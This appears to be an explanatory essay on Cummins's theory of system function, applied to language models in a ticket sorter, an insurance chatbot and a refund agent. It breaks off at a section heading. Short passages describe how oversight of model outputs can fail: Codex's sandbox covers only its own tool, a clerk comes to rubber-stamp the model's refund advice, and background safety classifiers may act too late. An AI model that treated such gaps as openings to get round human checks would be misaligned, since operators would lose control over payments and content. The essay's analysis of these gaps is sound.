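# System functions and language models: how the surrounding system fixes what a model does

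## What are the weights, the scaffold and the "function" of a model?

A part of a system has a system function when it contributes to something the whole system can do. The heart, for example, contributes to the circulation of blood by pumping. In *Functional Analysis* (1975), the philosopher Robert Cummins argued that scientists attribute functions to parts mainly to explain what the containing system does, not why the parts are there.

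Engineers put the same trained language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and similar products, into very different systems. One company uses it to sort incoming mail, another puts it behind a chat window, and a third lets it edit code and run commands with nobody approving each step. People disagree about whether such a model is a tool or an agent. Cummins's account can help clarify that disagreement, but only if we distinguish the trained model from the software around it and use the word "function" in one sense at a time.

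### The weights

A language model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple units joined by connections. Each connection carries a number called a weight. Each unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs, puts the sum through a fixed formula and passes the result to the next layer (Millière and Buckner, *The Philosophy of Language Models*, 2026).

Text goes in as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. What comes out is a probability for every token in that vocabulary, namely the probability that this token comes next. Writing $\theta$ for the weights and $y_1, y_2, \dots$ for the tokens, the network computes

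$$p_\theta(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

for each candidate $y_t$. Multiplying these probabilities along a text gives the probability of the whole text, a step that *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) spells out.

Millière and Buckner give the example "The keys to the cabinet", which a grammatical writer continues with "are" and a careless one with "is", because "cabinet" is closer to the verb than "keys". Suppose a model gives "are" 70%, "were" 20% and "is" 10% (invented numbers, and a real model would spread some probability over thousands of other tokens). The program still has to pick a token, and it can do so in more than one way. If it always takes the most probable token, it picks "are" every time. If it draws at random in proportion to the probabilities, it picks "is" about one time in ten. Engineers can also adjust the temperature, a setting that sharpens or flattens the distribution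 before the draw. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to one, which raises "are" to about 91% and lowers "is" to about 2%. The weights are identical in every case. The program then appends the chosen token to the input and runs the network again, so a reply of 200 tokens takes 200 rounds.

The weights get their values in two stages. In pretraining, a training program works through a huge body of text and code, often trillions of words, and adjusts the weights to make the token that actually came next more probable. The usual penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token, so a probability of 70% gives a penalty of 0.36 and a probability of 10% gives 2.30. The result is a base model, which continues text plausibly but doesn't reliably follow instructions. Post-training then adjusts the same weights, first on examples of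 prompts with good responses and then with human rankings of responses, to favour answers that are helpful, honest and harmless. Developers increasingly use post-training for planning, calling other programs and recovering from errors, according to *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, a survey of AI agents by Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026).

After training, the weights normally stay fixed while the model is in use. Guo and colleagues point out that the "same frozen model" still adapts to instructions, examples and documents. It adapts because these are part of the input, and a different input gives different probabilities.

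### The scaffold

A file of weights does nothing by itself. The scaffold is the software that feeds it text and uses its output. Engineers often call this software a "harness". De Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, complains with some justification that people also use the word for entire products and for the programs that run benchmark tests.

OpenAI's Codex CLI, a program that edits software on the user's own computer, is a good example of how the parts work. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) follows a request to add an architecture diagram to a project's README file.

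The user's sentence is a small part of what reaches the model. An input builder assembles general instructions, descriptions of the available programs, a note on which folders can be changed and when to ask for permission, and the current working directory, then adds the user's sentence at the end. Part of the builder runs on the user's machine, and an OpenAI server sets the order of the first few items.

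Next, the sampler draws tokens from the model's probabilities in one of the ways described earlier. Its settings can change while the weights stay the same, so *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) lists temperature and sampling strategy among the scaffold's settings. Users rarely see the sampler as separate from the model because it usually runs on the model provider's servers.

In Bolin's example, the first output is a request to run a command that prints the README. This is still only text, so an output parser has to recognise it as a request, separate the command from the rest and pass it on. As Guo and colleagues write, "a proposal is not an executed action." The scaffold can also refuse the request, or hold it until the user approves.

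If the request goes through, the scaffold runs an external tool, in this case the computer's command line. Other external tools include web search, browsers and other language models. The model's output affects things outside the conversation through these tools, and the protections around them can be patchy. Bolin notes that the sandbox in Codex, which restricts the files and networks a command can reach, covers only Codex's own command-line tool. Tools that the user connects from elsewhere must implement their own safeguards.

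The model keeps no record of the previous call, so the scaffold has to send it the earlier conversation along with the contents of the README. Codex sends the entire conversation again each time, with the new result added at the end. A model has a context window, a maximum number of tokens for one call, so Codex replaces the conversation with a shorter stand-in once it passes a set length. Other scaffolds also keep notes between sessions, in plain text files or small databases.

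The scaffold then repeats the whole cycle of building the input, sampling, parsing, acting and recording the result. This cycle is called the agent loop, and it needs a stop rule. In Codex, the loop ends when the output contains a message for the user and no further tool request. The scaffold in *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) similarly ends the loop when the model's output delivers a result. The model's output triggers the stop only because a programmer wrote code that ends the loop on such output. The programmer could also add a limit on steps, time or money, which would end the loop whatever the model produced.

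Not every scaffold has all of these parts. A mail sorter, for example, can work without a loop or external tools. Authors also divide the scaffold differently. Guo and colleagues name six components, one of which covers tests, permission checks and undoing mistakes. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reduces the scaffold to context management, which means giving the model exactly the text it needs at each step. This is partly right, since text in the context window is the only thing that reaches a text model's weights during use. But it seems to leave out what the scaffold does with the model's output, such as running a command that deletes a folder, which takes effect even if no report of it gets back to the model.

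### Three senses of "function"

In mathematics, a function is a rule that assigns an output to each input. A model's weights and architecture together determine a function in this sense, which maps token sequences to probabilities. In a second sense, a thing's function is the role it plays in a larger system. In a third sense, it is the thing's purpose, or what it is supposed to do.

Moving a model from one system to another affects each sense of "function" differently. The mapping stays the same, though the new system may supply inputs that the old one never did. The role can change completely. Whether the purpose changes depends on whose purpose counts. The training history stays the same, but the new operator may want something that the developer never had in mind.

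Consider the sentence "The function of a language model is to predict the next token." As a claim about the mapping it is close to true by definition. As a claim about purpose it fits pretraining fairly well and post-training rather badly. As a claim about role it is false of most systems that contain a language model, since nobody installs a mail sorter to find out which token comes next. The trouble starts when someone builds an argument on the sentence:

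> A language model's function is to predict the next token. So a model connected to a company's bank account only predicts tokens, and therefore plays no part in deciding where the money goes.

The first line is true only as a claim about the mapping. The last line is about the model's role, and it doesn't follow. If the scaffold parses the model's output as payment orders and carries them out, the model's predictions help determine who gets paid. The same inference would be plainly wrong for a thermostat, whose metal strip only bends as the temperature changes but switches the heating on and off by bending.

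A closely related argument is that because developers pretrain models to predict tokens, the models only predict tokens and therefore can't reason. Millière and Buckner call this the "redescription fallacy". They argue that it leaves out later training, which has other objectives, and wrongly treats the objective that shaped a system as a full description of what the system does. Rejecting this argument doesn't show that any model reasons, which would take evidence about the trained model.

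The reverse confusion is also possible. A developer who has watched a model book flights all week may come to think of the weights as a flight-booking agent. This attributes the system's role to the mapping, even though the same weights book no flights when used in the mail sorter.

Philosophers have more careful versions of the second and third senses. The *system function* of a part is its contribution to a capacity of the system that contains it, relative to an explanation of that capacity. The *proper function* of a thing is what it is supposed to do because of its history of selection, reproduction or design, even if it can't do it. In *Doing Things with Things*, the philosopher Beth Preston illustrates the difference with a spoon. Its proper function is to stir and carry food. In a band that uses spoons as percussion, its system function is to make a sharp click in time with the music.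 A spoon with a snapped handle is still supposed to stir, which is why we can call it broken.

Preston holds that artefacts have both proper functions and system functions, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artifact* entry reports. Preston takes the idea of proper function from the philosopher Ruth Millikan and that of system function from Cummins. Preston's wording limits system functions to occasional uses outside a thing's design, but this limit is unnecessary on Cummins's account. When a cook stirs soup with a spoon, stirring is both the spoon's proper function and its system function.

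### Tool and agent

The *tool label* classifies an AI system as an instrument that people use, and the *agent label* classifies it as something that pursues goals by acting.

Both labels are less precise than they sound. The philosopher Randall Dipert, whose scheme the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, calls a stone an "instrument" if someone finds it and hammers with it, and a "tool" only if someone has shaped it for the purpose. By that standard, every language model is a tool because people built it for use, and so is every autonomous system that contains one. Someone who calls an AI system "just a tool" presumably means more than this, perhaps that the only goals involved are the user's.

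Guo and colleagues define an agent in a way that an engineer can check. An agent organises five operations around a task: it perceives, keeps track of the state of the task, reasons and decides, acts, and adapts to feedback. A single model call doesn't qualify, nor does a script that runs the same way whatever happens. De Macedo agrees that a system without this loop is "a generator, not an agent". *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) uses a broader definition, which treats a single call with no external action as a degenerate case of an agent call. All three apply the word "agent" to a system or to a run of one, never to the weights alone. This is some evidence of how engineers use the word. It is weaker evidence about where the pursuit of goals comes from, because the weights supply the plans and the proposed actions, and developers now train for both.

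"Tool" has two senses here. An external tool is a program that a scaffold lets the model call, such as the command line in Codex. A programmer who regards Codex itself as a tool is applying the tool label. The argument "the model uses tools, so it can't be a mere tool" confuses the two senses. A currency converter that looks up today's exchange rate also calls an external program, and hardly anyone would consider it an agent.

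Suppose someone copies one file of weights, unchanged, into a mail sorter, a chat service and a program that edits code in a loop. The mail sorter looks like a tool, and the code-editing program meets Guo and colleagues' definition of an agent, yet both use the same weights. Should we call the file a tool, an agent, both, or neither until someone builds a system around it?

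## How does Cummins's account of function work?

Whether a file of weights is a tool, an agent or neither depends partly on what it takes for a part to have a role in a larger system. Cummins explained this using hearts, kidneys and factory workers as examples. He began by criticizing two assumptions that he said almost all other philosophers made. The first is that scientists mention a thing's function in order to explain why the thing is there. The second is that a thing's function consists of the effects that help the containing system with some particular activity or condition, such as staying alive. Anyone who holds both views will think that animals have hearts because hearts circulate the blood and circulation keeps animals alive.

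### Does its function explain why the heart is there?

In 1959 the philosopher of science Carl Hempel tried to set out functional explanations as deductions. Applied to the heart, the deduction goes like this:

1. This animal is working properly.
2. It can work properly only if its blood circulates.
3. If it had a heart, its blood would circulate.
4. So it has a heart.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because something other than a heart might be circulating the blood. Changing line 3 to "Its blood would circulate only if it had a heart" would make the deduction valid, but the new line is false, since surgeons have kept vertebrates alive with implanted artificial pumps. Hempel saw this dilemma himself. In 1961, Ernest Nagel accepted the stronger premise and defended it with the example of chlorophyll, which green plants need for photosynthesis as far as anyone knows. Cummins replies that this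 may be true of chlorophyll, but it doesn't make the premise about hearts true.

Kidneys are a problem for Nagel's claim even if a defender limits it to normal circumstances, with no surgeons involved. One kidney is enough to remove waste from the blood, so in normal circumstances nobody needs the left one for this, yet removing waste is plainly its function. Someone might answer that only the pair has this function, but Cummins points out that scientists who had discovered only the left kidney would then have been wrong about its function, whatever function they gave it.

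We can infer at most, then, that an animal whose blood circulates contains a circulator of some kind. Cummins also has a deeper objection. We can work out a building's height from the length of its shadow, but the shadow isn't the reason the building is that tall. Even if we could deduce the heart from the circulation, we wouldn't have learned what caused the heart to be there. This objection holds even if we reject the theory that explanation is deduction from laws, because we would still have to name causes of the heart's presence. Cummins notes in *"How does it work?" vs. "What are the laws?"* that few philosophers still defend that theory.

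We sometimes explain why a thing is there by saying what it does. If someone asks why a sundial has an upright pointer, "it casts a shadow that shows the time" is a good answer. Cummins thinks it is good because it gives the reason of whoever put the pointer there. Suppose instead that the pointer is a stone that fell from a ruined building and stuck in a mosaic, and that local people have told the time by it for centuries. Showing the time may well be the stone's function now, but the stone isn't there because it casts a shadow. Nobody put hearts or chlorophyll in place for a reason either, so this kind of explanation doesn't work for them.

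Cummins argues that natural selection can't take the place of the missing designer. He thinks it misunderstands evolution to say that animals have hearts now because hearts helped earlier animals survive. His example is the contractile vacuole, a small structure that pumps excess water out of single-celled organisms in fresh water. Some marine species have it too, although their problem is too little water. He argues that the explanation of its presence is almost certainly the same in both groups, so it can't be that the vacuole removes excess water. An organism has the structures that its inherited genetic plan specifies, whatever those structures do. Mutation changes the plans, and selection only removes some of them.

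McClamrock replies to this in *Functional Analysis and Etiology* (1993). The pumping of an animal's heart didn't produce that heart, but the pumping of earlier hearts helped their owners survive and breed, and so helped determine which plans later animals inherited. The randomness of mutations shows only that selection isn't the whole explanation. McClamrock seems right, but Cummins repeats in a later paper, *Neo-teleology*, that a trait's function doesn't explain its presence, and adds that supposing otherwise trivialises natural selection.

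The rest of Cummins's account could still be right even if he is wrong on this point. McClamrock agrees with him that the main point of functional analysis is to explain what a system can do now. William Harvey, for example, could find out how blood circulates without knowing anything about natural selection.

### Do functions have to serve a fixed goal?

The heart pumps blood and also makes a noise, but only the pumping seems to be its function. Hempel separated the two by counting as functions only the effects that help keep the animal in "proper working order". Cummins objects that being in proper working order just means being able to perform one's functions properly. We would then need to know the animal's functions before we could identify the heart's, and if the animal's functions depend on a larger system, we would have the same problem for that system.

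We could avoid the circle by naming the goal without using the word "function", for example as life or health, but these goals give the wrong results. In some species of salmon, the sex organs kill the fish by working as they should. Adrenalin speeds up the metabolism, which helps overweight people lose harmful fat, but nobody thinks this is its function.

The survival of the species is a better candidate. It gives the right result for the salmon, and it makes pumping out water the vacuole's function only in fresh water, where there is excess water. But Cummins asks us to imagine that flying stops helping pigeons survive as a species, perhaps because they have plenty of food and no serious predators, so that flight only wastes energy. We would still say that their wings enable them to fly, and an anatomist would still want to know how.

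McClamrock answers that the pigeon example only rules out *present* usefulness as the test of function. Flight helped pigeons in the past, and that could be what makes it the function of their wings. But the anatomist can study the bones and muscles without first settling whether flight was ever useful, which is what Cummins wants the example to show.

Cummins also objects that goals don't explain why biologists call certain effects functions. Even if biologists used the word "function" for exactly those effects that help a species survive, we would only know which effects they call functions. He thinks they use the word because of the kind of explanation they are giving.

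### Two ways to explain what a thing can do

A disposition is a tendency to behave in a certain way under certain conditions. Sugar is soluble even when dry, because it would dissolve if someone put it in water. Not everything dissolves in water, so sugar's solubility needs explaining. When discussing a system and its parts, Cummins usually calls dispositions "capacities", mainly because it sounds more natural to say that hearts can pump than that they are disposed to pump.

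One way to explain a disposition is to bring it under a general law. Cummins takes the example of "elevancy", a made-up word for an object's tendency to rise in water of its own accord. By Archimedes' principle, water pushes a submerged object upwards with a force equal to the weight of the water it displaces. For an object of mass $m$ and watertight volume $V$, in water of density $\rho$ and with gravitational acceleration $g$, the net upward force on release is

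$$f = (\rho V - m)\,g$$

which is positive exactly when $m/V < \rho$, that is, when the object is less dense than water. A one-litre block of wood with a mass of 0.6 kg displaces 1 kg of water, so when we let go of it the net force is about 3.9 newtons upwards, and it rises. The same laws apply to stones, which sink. Nothing in the explanation mentions parts of the block or what they do. Cummins calls this the *subsumption strategy*.

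The *analytical strategy* breaks a capacity down into other capacities of the system or its parts. When the parts exercise these capacities in an organised way, the system exercises the original capacity. Cummins says "programmed" rather than "organised", meaning only that someone could draw the organisation as a flow chart.

Cummins's clearest example is an assembly line. The line can produce a car because each worker or machine can complete one task and the tasks happen in the right order. A worker may also be able to sing, do accounts and repair the coffee machine, but his function on the line is whichever of his abilities we have to mention to explain how the line produces cars. If the line also makes vans, an ability that plays no part in making cars may be his function in making vans.

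A circuit diagram gives the same kind of explanation. Each symbol represents any component with a certain electrical capacity, whatever its material, and the lines show how the components connect. Someone who can read the diagram can see how the device works.

Scientists can apply the strategy again to the parts. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Role Theories of Functional Explanation* illustrates this with colour vision. We can see colours partly because three kinds of cone cell in the retina respond differently to different wavelengths, and because other cells combine their responses into a signal for the brain. The cones respond as they do because of their pigments, which in turn respond as they do because of how their molecules change in light. At some point the explanation relies on general laws instead, so a single explanation can use both strategies.

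An analysis can also turn out to be wrong, even if it can be drawn as a flow chart. The behaviourist John Watson explained how an animal runs a maze as a chain of simple conditioned responses, each setting off the next. His explanation follows the strategy, but Cummins says it "proved to be of limited value".

### The definition

Cummins can now say what a function is. Relative to an analytical account $A$ of $s$'s capacity to $\psi$, $x$ functions as a $\phi$ in $s$ if and only if:

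- $x$ is capable of $\phi$-ing in $s$; and
- $A$ gives an appropriate and adequate account of how $s$ is able to $\psi$, in part by appealing to $x$'s capacity to $\phi$ in $s$.

The letters $\phi$ and $\psi$ stand for things that a part or a system can do.

| Symbol | Meaning | Heart | Assembly line |
|---|---|---|---|
| $s$ | the containing system | the circulatory system | the line |
| $\psi$ | the capacity we want to explain | carrying oxygen, food and waste | producing cars |
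| $x$ | the part | the heart | the worker at one point |
| $\phi$ | what the part contributes | pumping | fitting doors |
| $A$ | the analysis | the physiology of circulation | the list of tasks and their order |

On Cummins's account, a part must be able to perform its function. If pumping is the function of an animal's heart, then that heart can pump. This seems to leave no room for a diseased heart that is supposed to pump but can't, though Conley (2023) disputes this in *Dispositionalism and Dysfunction*. The requirement also means that a part doesn't get a function just because a designer or user hopes it will do something.

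To have a function, a part must also have an ability that appears in an adequate explanation of what the system can do. A spare pump on a shelf can pump, but it doesn't function as a pump in anything. Conley describes adequacy in terms of the conditions that trigger each capacity and the result that follows. The heart's pumping helps to trigger the blood's capacity to carry materials round the body, and the arrival of those materials triggers the capillaries' capacity to exchange them with the cells. If we can trace an unbroken path like this from the conditions that start the whole system to its final result, we have explained how the system produces that result, but any gap leaves the explanation incomplete.

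The definition handles the examples that caused trouble for Hempel and Nagel, because it doesn't require us to deduce that the part must be there. An artificial pump that replaces a patient's heart functions as a pump for the same reason the heart did. The left kidney has its function even though the right one could manage alone, because the left kidney's filtering is part of how this particular body removes waste.

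The opening words, "relative to an analytical account", mean that on Cummins's view nothing has a function without such an account in the background. "The heart functions as a pump" sounds true without qualification only because people already have the circulation of the blood in mind.

Cummins adds a variant for cases where we explain what a whole system does by listing its own activities. Someone who knows nothing about cooking can bake a cake by following a recipe. Stirring has a function in this process, such as keeping the mixture from sticking to the pot, though it isn't the cook's function to stir. Stirring may have a different function in another recipe or at a later step in the same one.

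### When is an analysis worth having?

The definition might still count making noise as a function of the heart. Cummins himself constructs an analysis in which every part of the circulatory system makes its own sound, and together these sounds make up a general circulatory noise. The heartbeat makes this noise throb, at a tempo that varies with the heart rate. All of this is presumably true, which raises the question of whether the heart's function is to produce a throbbing sound.

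Cummins answers with three measures of how much an analysis explains:

- how much less sophisticated the parts' capacities are than the capacity of the whole;
- how different in type they are from it;
- how complex the organisation is that gets from the parts' capacities to the whole's.

If the parts of a system do simple things and the whole does something difficult and quite different, the way the parts are organised must explain the difference. Cummins's best example is a computer, which can solve problems in logic although its parts do little more than store ones and zeros. Because most of the explanation lies in the organisation, the same explanation might apply to a person and a machine that solve the same problem.

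The noise analysis does badly on all three measures. It explains a sound by smaller sounds that aren't much simpler than the whole or different in type, and it involves hardly any organisation beyond the parts sounding at once. General laws could explain the noise almost as well. Cummins concludes that talk of functions here is "comparatively strained and pointless".

Cummins doesn't say it is false. The measures are a matter of degree, and he gives no threshold below which an analysis stops conferring functions, which he admits "may be philosophically disappointing". He also allows that a better analysis could give the noise a function. If a psychologist explained some state of mind partly by the regular thump of the heart, calling the heart a noise-maker wouldn't even sound odd.

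This makes the account less dependent on people's interests than some summaries suggest. According to Weber (2026), in *Causal Role Theories*, the heart's function would be to make thumping noises if the investigation aimed to understand the sounds of circulation. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy likewise describes Cummins as holding that only researchers' interests separate genuine functions from other effects. Interests do decide which capacity someone sets out to explain, but a cardiologist fascinated by circulatory noise still has only a poor analysis of it, because wanting to explain something doesn't make its organisation more complex. Critics still object that the account is too permissive, and its lack of a threshold gives their objection some support.

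### Systems that nothing contains

A part has a function only because of what it contributes to a containing system. A system that isn't part of anything larger, such as an animal considered on its own, therefore has no function. A bee has a function in a hive, and an employee has one in a corporation, because they help to explain the capacities of the hive and the corporation.

We can still analyse such an animal. A biologist can explain how a single-celled organism avoids bursting in fresh water by describing what its contractile vacuole does. This explanation gives the vacuole a function whether or not the organism has one.

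Cummins's definition avoids the regress that he found in Hempel's account. If the heart's function had to serve a function of the animal, we would have to find the animal's function first. On Cummins's definition, the heart's pumping only has to help explain something the circulatory system can do, such as carry oxygen. The system has that capacity whether or not carrying oxygen is also its function in something larger.

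### Mechanisms and levels

In *Role Functions, Mechanisms, and Hierarchy* (2001), Carl Craver keeps the definition but isn't satisfied with the three measures. Cummins never explains what makes one capacity "less sophisticated" than another or "different in type", and he leaves "organised" almost as vague. Craver sees the measures as signs of a good analysis and wants to know what makes it good. He proposes taking $s$ to be a mechanism, a collection of parts whose organised activities regularly lead from some starting conditions to some end result.

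He explains organisation by comparing the circulatory system with a glass of gin, using four tests from the philosopher William Wimsatt. We can exchange portions of the gin without changing its total volume. Adding or removing some gives us more or less of the same thing, and dividing it up and pouring it back together makes no difference. The portions also don't help or hinder one another in making up the volume. None of this holds for the circulatory system. A kidney can't take the heart's place, and taking the parts out and putting them back at random would kill the animal. Each portion of gin adds to the volume without having a particular place in a mechanism.

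A part's role in a mechanism also depends on its place and timing. The heart has to connect to the right vessels and be the right size for them. Its chambers fill and empty in turn, and blood returning from the body has to go through the lungs before the heart pumps it back to the body. A full description of the heart's role includes how it fits into this arrangement. Scientists can use these details to test a claim about a part's role. If the part is in the wrong place or works too slowly, it can't have that role. They can also remove, move or replace the part and see what changes.

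Craver separates three ways of describing what a part does. We can describe the part in isolation, as when we say that the heart contracts. The other two match his slogan for research, "Up for roles, down for mechanisms." We can look up to the larger mechanism and say that the heart pumps blood through the body, which it could do only with blood and vessels in place. Or we can look down at the muscle cells whose activity makes up the contraction.

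Cummins defines a function as a capacity that we single out by its role in an analysis, which leaves unclear whether the function is the capacity or the role. Craver thinks a complete description needs both, since we can know one without the other. For example, someone may know that spark plugs make sparks without knowing what the sparks do in an engine.

A part of one mechanism is often a mechanism itself, so "part" and "system" are relative terms. The heart is a part when we explain circulation and a system when we explain its contraction. The top level of the hierarchy depends on what someone wants to explain, which needn't be anything good for the animal. Heart disease has mechanisms too, and cholesterol can have a role in a heart attack.

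Craver recognises that some systems, such as formal and procedural ones, aren't mechanisms in his sense. He asks only that anyone who assigns roles in them say what their organisation consists of. In the scaffold around a language model, order clearly matters, because the parser can't act on text the sampler hasn't produced yet. The way the parts act on one another also matters. Physical position matters much less than it does for a heart. In Codex, for example, the weights can run on a distant server while the command line runs on the user's computer, as long as the two can exchange text.

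## How can the same weights be a classifier, a chatbot and an agent?

The AI company Anthropic sells a small language model, Claude Haiku 5.5, for all three jobs. Its product page, *Claude Haiku 5.5*, lists classifying text in bulk, chat and live support, and coding as a subagent, which is an agent that does part of a larger task for another agent. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Haiku 4.5* describes similar uses for the previous version, such as chat assistants, customer service and pair programming.

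Product pages are good evidence of what a company sells a model for, but only weak evidence of how well the model does it. Anthropic also keeps Haiku 5.5's weights private, so outsiders can't check that every customer gets exactly the same ones. But one product sold for three kinds of system is close enough to one set of weights to be a useful example.

Let $f$ be the mapping from input text to next-token probabilities, and let $S$ be a deployed system that contains it. Strictly speaking, a mapping can't move a support ticket or pay a customer, so the part of $S$ is a running copy of the network that computes $f$. A customer's request $r$ then goes through $S$ like this:

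$$r \;\xrightarrow{\;b\;}\; c \;\xrightarrow{\;f\;}\; y \;\xrightarrow{\;u\;}\; \text{effect}$$

The input builder $b$ turns the request into the full input text $c$. The network computes probabilities from $c$, and the sampler draws the output text $y$ from them, one token at a time. The rest of the software and any people involved then use the output in some way $u$. In an agent loop, the effect of that use becomes part of the next input.

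An engineer can change this chain in three places. Changing $u$ puts the same outputs to another use. Changing $b$ gives the network different inputs, which may bring out behaviour that nobody has seen before. Retraining replaces $f$, and it is the only one of the three that changes the weights, though people describe all three as "using the model for something else".

On Cummins's definition, we can't say what $f$ contributes until we have picked a capacity of $S$ to explain.

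### Sorting tickets

An online shop might want to send each support ticket to the right team. Anthropic's developer guide *Ticket routing* includes code for this and recommends Haiku 5.5 as the model.

The input builder pastes the customer's message into a fixed prompt. The prompt contains a description of the job, three permitted labels (support, feedback and complaints; order tracking; refunds and exchanges), worked examples, and an instruction to reason briefly and then give one label. The code then searches the output for the label, which the shop's software can use to choose a team.

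We want to explain the system's capacity to get tickets to the right team. The network contributes by giving a high probability to the label that fits the message. The other parts are the template, the sampler, the code that finds the label and the shop's list of teams.

In one worked example, a customer who can't get past the pop-ups on a website asks the company to open their account and say which address is on file. The correct output is the label for support, feedback and complaints, so the ticket moves but nobody opens the account. If the system had a program for looking up accounts, the correct output for the same message would be very different.

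The sorter can have the capacity to sort tickets even if it makes some mistakes. Anthropic's example of a target is 95% accuracy on 100 test tickets. Anthropic also warns that the sorter is likely to get some messages wrong, such as an angry one where the output reflects the anger instead of the request. An analysis of the sorter should explain these errors as well as the successes.

### Answering customers

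Anthropic's *Customer support agent* is a guide to building a chatbot for an imaginary insurance company. The code uses a larger model by default, but Anthropic suggests Haiku 5.5 for some conversations where speed matters more.

In this system, the input contains facts about the company, sample conversations, rules such as not making unauthorised promises, and the whole conversation so far. The programmer starts the stored conversation with a user message containing the instructions and an assistant reply, "Understood", which no model produced. The network has no record of its earlier calls, so it processes this reply as it would one it had produced.

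The code normally displays the output. But if the output is a request for an insurance quote, with the car's make, model, year and mileage and the driver's age, the code passes these details to a quote program. The code then adds the price to the conversation and calls the model again, so the customer gets the price in a sentence.

The system can discuss insurance and quote prices because the network produces suitable replies and correctly filled-in quote requests, and the quote program supplies the prices. (In the guide, the quote program is a dummy that always returns $100 a month.) If a customer gets a wrong price, we can check whether the model's output contained the wrong mileage or the quote program made a calculation error.

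Despite the guide's title, the code contains no agent loop. After a quote request, the program calls the model exactly once more, and it reports an error if that call produces another request and no text. A programmer could replace the extra call with an agent loop in a few lines of code, without changing the weights.

### Acting in a loop

Suppose the online shop now builds an agent to settle refund requests, from the first message to the payment or refusal. Its scaffold has programs for looking up orders, reading the refund rules, issuing refunds and writing to customers. The capacity we want to explain is now settling refund requests, and the network contributes by choosing a suitable next action on each pass through the loop, given what has happened so far.

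The shop doesn't have to write or run all of this itself. Anthropic's *Guides to common use cases* describes three ways to build on its models. A developer can write the loop and run the tools, use Anthropic's loop in a process that the developer operates, or leave the loop, the tools and the computers they run on to Anthropic. The choice greatly affects who can inspect the system or switch it off, but the network's function can be to select the next action in all three arrangements.

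Ownership doesn't settle what counts as part of $S$, but a footnote by Cummins on the nervous system suggests a test. Something belongs to the nervous system if its capacities help to explain how the animal responds to stimuli, coordinates its movements and so on. Nobody doubted that glial cells were part of the brain, but Cummins thought it was an open question whether they were part of the nervous system or merely assisted it. By the same reasoning, the bank's payment service is part of the refund system if we want to explain how customers get their money, though the shop doesn't own it. A program that backs up old photographs isn't part of the refund system, even though it runs on the shop's own server.

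### How much does each analysis explain?

Cummins's three measures are how much simpler the parts' capacities are than the whole's, how different in type they are from the whole's, and how complex the organisation is. The three systems score differently on these measures.

| System | Capacity explained | Other parts | Contribution of the network | Work done by the organisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
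| Ticket sorter | getting tickets to the right team | prompt template, label finder, list of teams | making the fitting label probable | little |
| Chatbot | discussing insurance and quoting prices | stored conversation, company facts, quote program | suitable replies and quote requests | more |
| Refund agent | settling requests from start to finish | loop, order lookup, payment program, permission checks, stop rule | suitable next actions | usually most |

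Describing the surrounding system explains least about the ticket sorter. Labelling a message correctly is nearly as hard as getting it to the right team, and it is a similar kind of task. Once we know that the network can label messages, little is left to explain.

Saying that the network only assigns probabilities to tokens is not enough to explain how the system sorts tickets. A network that gave all three labels the same probability would also fit that description, but the tickets would go to teams at random. To explain why refund requests reach the refund team, we have to add that the network makes the *fitting* label probable. This brings back most of the sophistication that the description left out, so the gap between what the network does and what the system does is smaller than the description suggests.

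The result on the measures is poor because the network does nearly all the difficult work. Someone who wants to know how the sorting works should analyse the network itself. Its units only multiply, add and apply a fixed formula, yet together they distinguish a complaint from a refund request, so much of the explanation lies in how they are organised. In that analysis, the network is the containing system and its layers are the parts with functions.

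The chatbot can answer a follow-up question like "And what if my daughter drives it?" because the system stores the conversation, while the network itself keeps nothing between calls. The system also includes a quote program, because the network can't be relied on to calculate quotes. The program can't handle the customer's wording, so the network does that.

The refund agent usually does best. The network outputs text, and the system finds orders and moves money. But a long list of parts can be misleading. If a programmer has fixed the order of the steps (find the order, check the rules, pay or refuse), we can draw a detailed flow chart that explains a lot. If the scaffold is a bare loop and the network's outputs determine the order, the flow chart shrinks to "get the next action, carry it out, repeat". This second kind of agent may be able to do more, but an analysis that treats the network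 as a single part explains less of how the agent works.

### A thousand refund requests

This invented example changes only $u$. Suppose the shop runs the network on 1,000 refund requests, using the same prompt each time, which includes the refund rules. Each output is either REFUND or REFUSE. In 20 cases the output is REFUND although the rules don't allow one. The shop saves the outputs in a file, which it could connect to any of three systems.

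In the classifier, REFUND sends the request to the team that handles valid claims, whose staff check every claim from scratch. The 20 errors send 20 tickets to the wrong team, which wastes some time, but nobody receives money by mistake.

In the adviser, a simple stand-in for the chatbot, a clerk reads the output and decides what to do. The clerk accepts a quarter of the wrong advice, so the 20 errors lead to 5 wrong payments.

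In the agent, the word REFUND triggers the payment program. The 20 errors lead to 20 wrong payments.

If $a$ is the share of wrong REFUND outputs that the rest of the system turns into payments, the number of wrong payments is

$$20 \times a$$

with $a$ equal to 0, ¼ and 1 in the three systems. The weights, the prompt and even the outputs are identical throughout. All of the difference comes from $a$, and nobody could find $a$ by studying the weights.

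The network's function differs too. We can test this easily by following Craver's advice to replace a part and see what changes. If we swap REFUND and REFUSE in some lines of the file, the classifier sends different tickets to the refund team, while the agent pays different people. The network's outputs therefore help explain who gets the money in the agent, but only who handles the ticket in the classifier.

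The value of $a$ can also change even if the software stays the same. Suppose the clerk gets tired, or comes to trust the model, and starts approving everything. Then $a$ rises from ¼ to 1, and the adviser leads to as many wrong payments as the agent. The clerk can still check payments but no longer functions as a check, because checking no longer helps explain who gets paid. The same could happen to the classifier if the refund team began to accept its labels without checking them.

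Developers of classifiers sometimes leave $u$ open on purpose. OpenAI's two gpt-oss-safeguard models take a written policy and a piece of content and judge whether the content breaks the policy. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), developers decide "how, if at all," to use these judgements. OpenAI uses a similar internal model, Safety Reasoner, in more than one way. In image and video generation, OpenAI uses it to block unsafe material as the material is produced. In some other cases, OpenAI runs the check in the background so that users don't have to wait, and can still step in if the check finds a problem. Content wrongly judged safe gets through in both arrangements, but in the second, even a correct judgement that content is unsafe may come too late to stop it reaching the user.

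### Ten steps instead of one

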